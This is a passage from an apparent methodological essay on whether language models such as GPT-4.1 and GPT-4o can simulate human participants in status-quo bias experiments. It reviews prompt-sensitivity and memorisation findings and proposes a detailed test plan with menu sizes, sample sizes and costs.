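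Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) show in *Mimicry Without Understanding* how shallow such matching can be. They told GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one prompt, they said people had chosen 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. That choice doesn't reveal a preference for either currency, since 28 is more than 26. Yet when the models then chose between a sure sum and a lottery that paid in either currency, they favored a sure sum in Tenits. The effect was about as strong as when the models were told that people had chosen 26 Tenits over 28 Tanas, which does reveal a preference.

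In another of their experiments, the models read the abstract of a research paper on loss aversion and then accepted or refused bets. After reading the abstract of a paper that reported losses weighing 1.96 times as much as gains, GPT-4o weighed losses 1.79 times as much. The figure was 1.04 with a paper that found almost no loss aversion and 1.09 with no paper. The models copied loss aversion even though the first paper describes it as a bias. They had been told to answer using only the information provided, so some of the copying came from following that instruction. The currency experiment had no such instruction, so it is better evidence.

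These experiments, on currencies and bets, did not test status-quo bias. They also put the findings in the prompt, whereas the worry about status-quo bias concerns findings in the training data. But they make it harder to treat bias in simulated participants as confirmation of bias in people. If a model has learned from many papers that people stick with the status quo, its simulated participants may do so for that reason alone.

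Horton and colleagues reply that memorizing isn't always a fault. A poor student of game theory memorizes the answer to one game, while a good one memorizes the principle and applies it to new games, and they think language models are often more like the good student. They also note that the bare models' choices in the money games differed from people's, although the original paper is almost certainly in the training data. That shows the models weren't reciting the published figures, though they may still have learned a general rule about what people do.

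Such a rule would do the most damage on the jobs question. Someone who knew that people tend to keep the status quo, but not how strongly, might answer as GPT-4.1 did and keep every job. Even the h of 1.26 from 1988 is less than half of GPT-4.1's. A good student would also need to know that the bias varies from question to question. GPT-4.1's answers on the investments seemed to reflect this, but that was because it gave almost everybody the same answer.

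### Small changes in the prompt

The investment question also shows how much a model's answers can depend on material unrelated to the choice. Given only the question, GPT-4.1 predicted that nearly everyone would choose the high-risk company, which has the higher average return, and only 28% of its predictions were right. When it was also given the personal details, the role and a chat about an unrelated subject, it predicted the moderate-risk company for nearly everyone, and 76% were right. Pilli and Nallur treat this as evidence that conversation brings the model closer to people. The extra text could equally have switched the model to a different answer that happened to suit most people.

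The answers flipped even more sharply on the transport question. In one group of 44 people, 38 would have taken the car for a ten-mile trip. GPT-4.1 chose public transport for all 44 when given only the question, for 31 when also given the personal details, and for none when given the whole conversation. Even a mild change of instructions, asking for natural answers, lowered h after the easy conversation from 1.50 to 0.99 on the budget question.

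A researcher who tries enough prompts can therefore find one that gives the desired result and report only that. Horton and colleagues suggest publishing all the code and repeating each experiment with many wordings. They did this with the snow-shovel question, using ten translations, ten new stories and ten stories that GPT-4 had designed to produce different answers. In the rewritten stories, simulated participants on the political right still found price rises fairer than those on the left did, though the pattern was less consistent in the translations. This is reassuring for the snow-shovel question, where the prompt states the political view that drives the answer. The status-quo questions depend on a few words about the present situation, and other changes in the text could more easily outweigh their effect.

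Prompts also leave things out, and the model fills them in. In a simulated hiring task, a minimum wage led employers to pick a dishwasher with about one more month of experience when the prompt didn't give the usual wage, and about three more months when it did. Horton and colleagues think that simulated employers without that figure guess it from what the applicants ask for. They argue that people fill gaps too, so experimenters face this problem with both. That is fair, since people answering the job question may imagine the friends they would leave behind. But a researcher can't assume that a model and a person fill the same gap in the same way.

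### A worked test plan

None of these experiments combined a neutral version, a random order of options and new questions, and none offered more than four options. A better test could use eight scenarios, the four from the 2021 repeat and four new ones, each with menus of two, four and ten options. Every menu needs a neutral version and a separate version with each option as the status quo, so there would be 3 + 5 + 11 = 19 versions per scenario and 152 in all. If 200 simulated participants answered every version once, each model would give 30,400 answers, a little over four times as many as Horton and colleagues collected from five models together.

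Several details of the procedure matter:

- Each answer needs its own session. When Yechiam and Tarabeih had GPT-4o answer a whole set of bets together, it copied the reported bias only where doing so cost nothing, so answers in one session influence each other.
- The software should shuffle the options every time. The status-quo versions that Pilli and Nallur wrote always listed the current option first, and a model that leans toward the first item would look biased toward the status quo.
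- Researchers should choose the personas using the neutral version alone, by finding the mix that best matches people's neutral choices. They should then leave the mix alone for the status-quo versions. Otherwise they could adjust the personas until the bias came out right.
- At least two wordings of the instructions are needed, and neither should mention bias.

The new scenarios should be unpublished, because anything online may end up in the next model's training data. Two of them could be old questions with the details changed, such as a school dividing its sports budget between swimming and football. The other two could be entirely new, such as a choir choosing a hall to rehearse in. Choosing either option should require an answer, so that a preference for doing nothing isn't mistaken for a preference for the status quo. Experiments with people have separated omission bias from status-quo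 bias, but *CogBias* (2026), a project to measure and reduce biases in language models, puts them under one heading.

The simplest score is the share of participants who keep the status quo, averaged over all the versions that have one. If the label has no effect, this average must equal one divided by the number of options, however popular each option is. For example, if 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of participants choose the four options regardless of which is labeled the status quo, the average is 25%. Comparing these versions with the neutral one shows which options gain most from the label.

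Testing menus of different sizes would also show which formula describes the bias. The table compares the 1988 equations with a logit model whose status-quo coefficient is the same for every menu. The logit column assumes that the options are equally popular and uses a coefficient of 0.63, which makes its predictions match those of the 1988 equations when there are four options.

| Number of options | Share keeping the status quo without bias | By the 1988 equations | By the logit model |
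|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 59% | 65% |
| Four | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| Ten | 10% | 26% | 17% |

With ten options, the two predictions differ by nine points. Nobody knows which is closer to what people would choose on these questions, because the 1988 questionnaire offered at most four options. If long menus strengthen the bias, as they did in the experiment with twenty lotteries, the share of people choosing the status quo could be higher than either prediction.

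The plan therefore still needs people, for the new scenarios and for the ten-option versions of the old ones. With 400 people in the status-quo versions of each menu and 200 in the neutral one, the total is 9,600. Pilli and Nallur paid $8 an hour for about eight minutes, or $1.07 a person, so the pay would be roughly $10,000 before the recruitment website's fees. With 400 people, the average share who keep the status quo has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, so a model that differs from people by more than about five points on a menu is a poor match. The comparison is less precise for h. For the jobs question after the easy conversation, the human h could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.10 and 0.82, so a model's h could fall almost anywhere in that range and seem to match.

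GPT-4.1's answers from the chatbot study show why one score isn't enough. On the budget question, its average of 70% is close to people's 68%, but it kept the even split every time, compared with 85% of people. On the jobs question, it kept the status quo every time, compared with 63% of people. A useful stand-in would have to come close to people's answers on each version as well as on average, and do as well on the new scenarios as on the old ones. If it matched people only on the old questions, it would probably be relying on published results, and researchers would have little reason to trust its answers to questions nobody has yet put to people.
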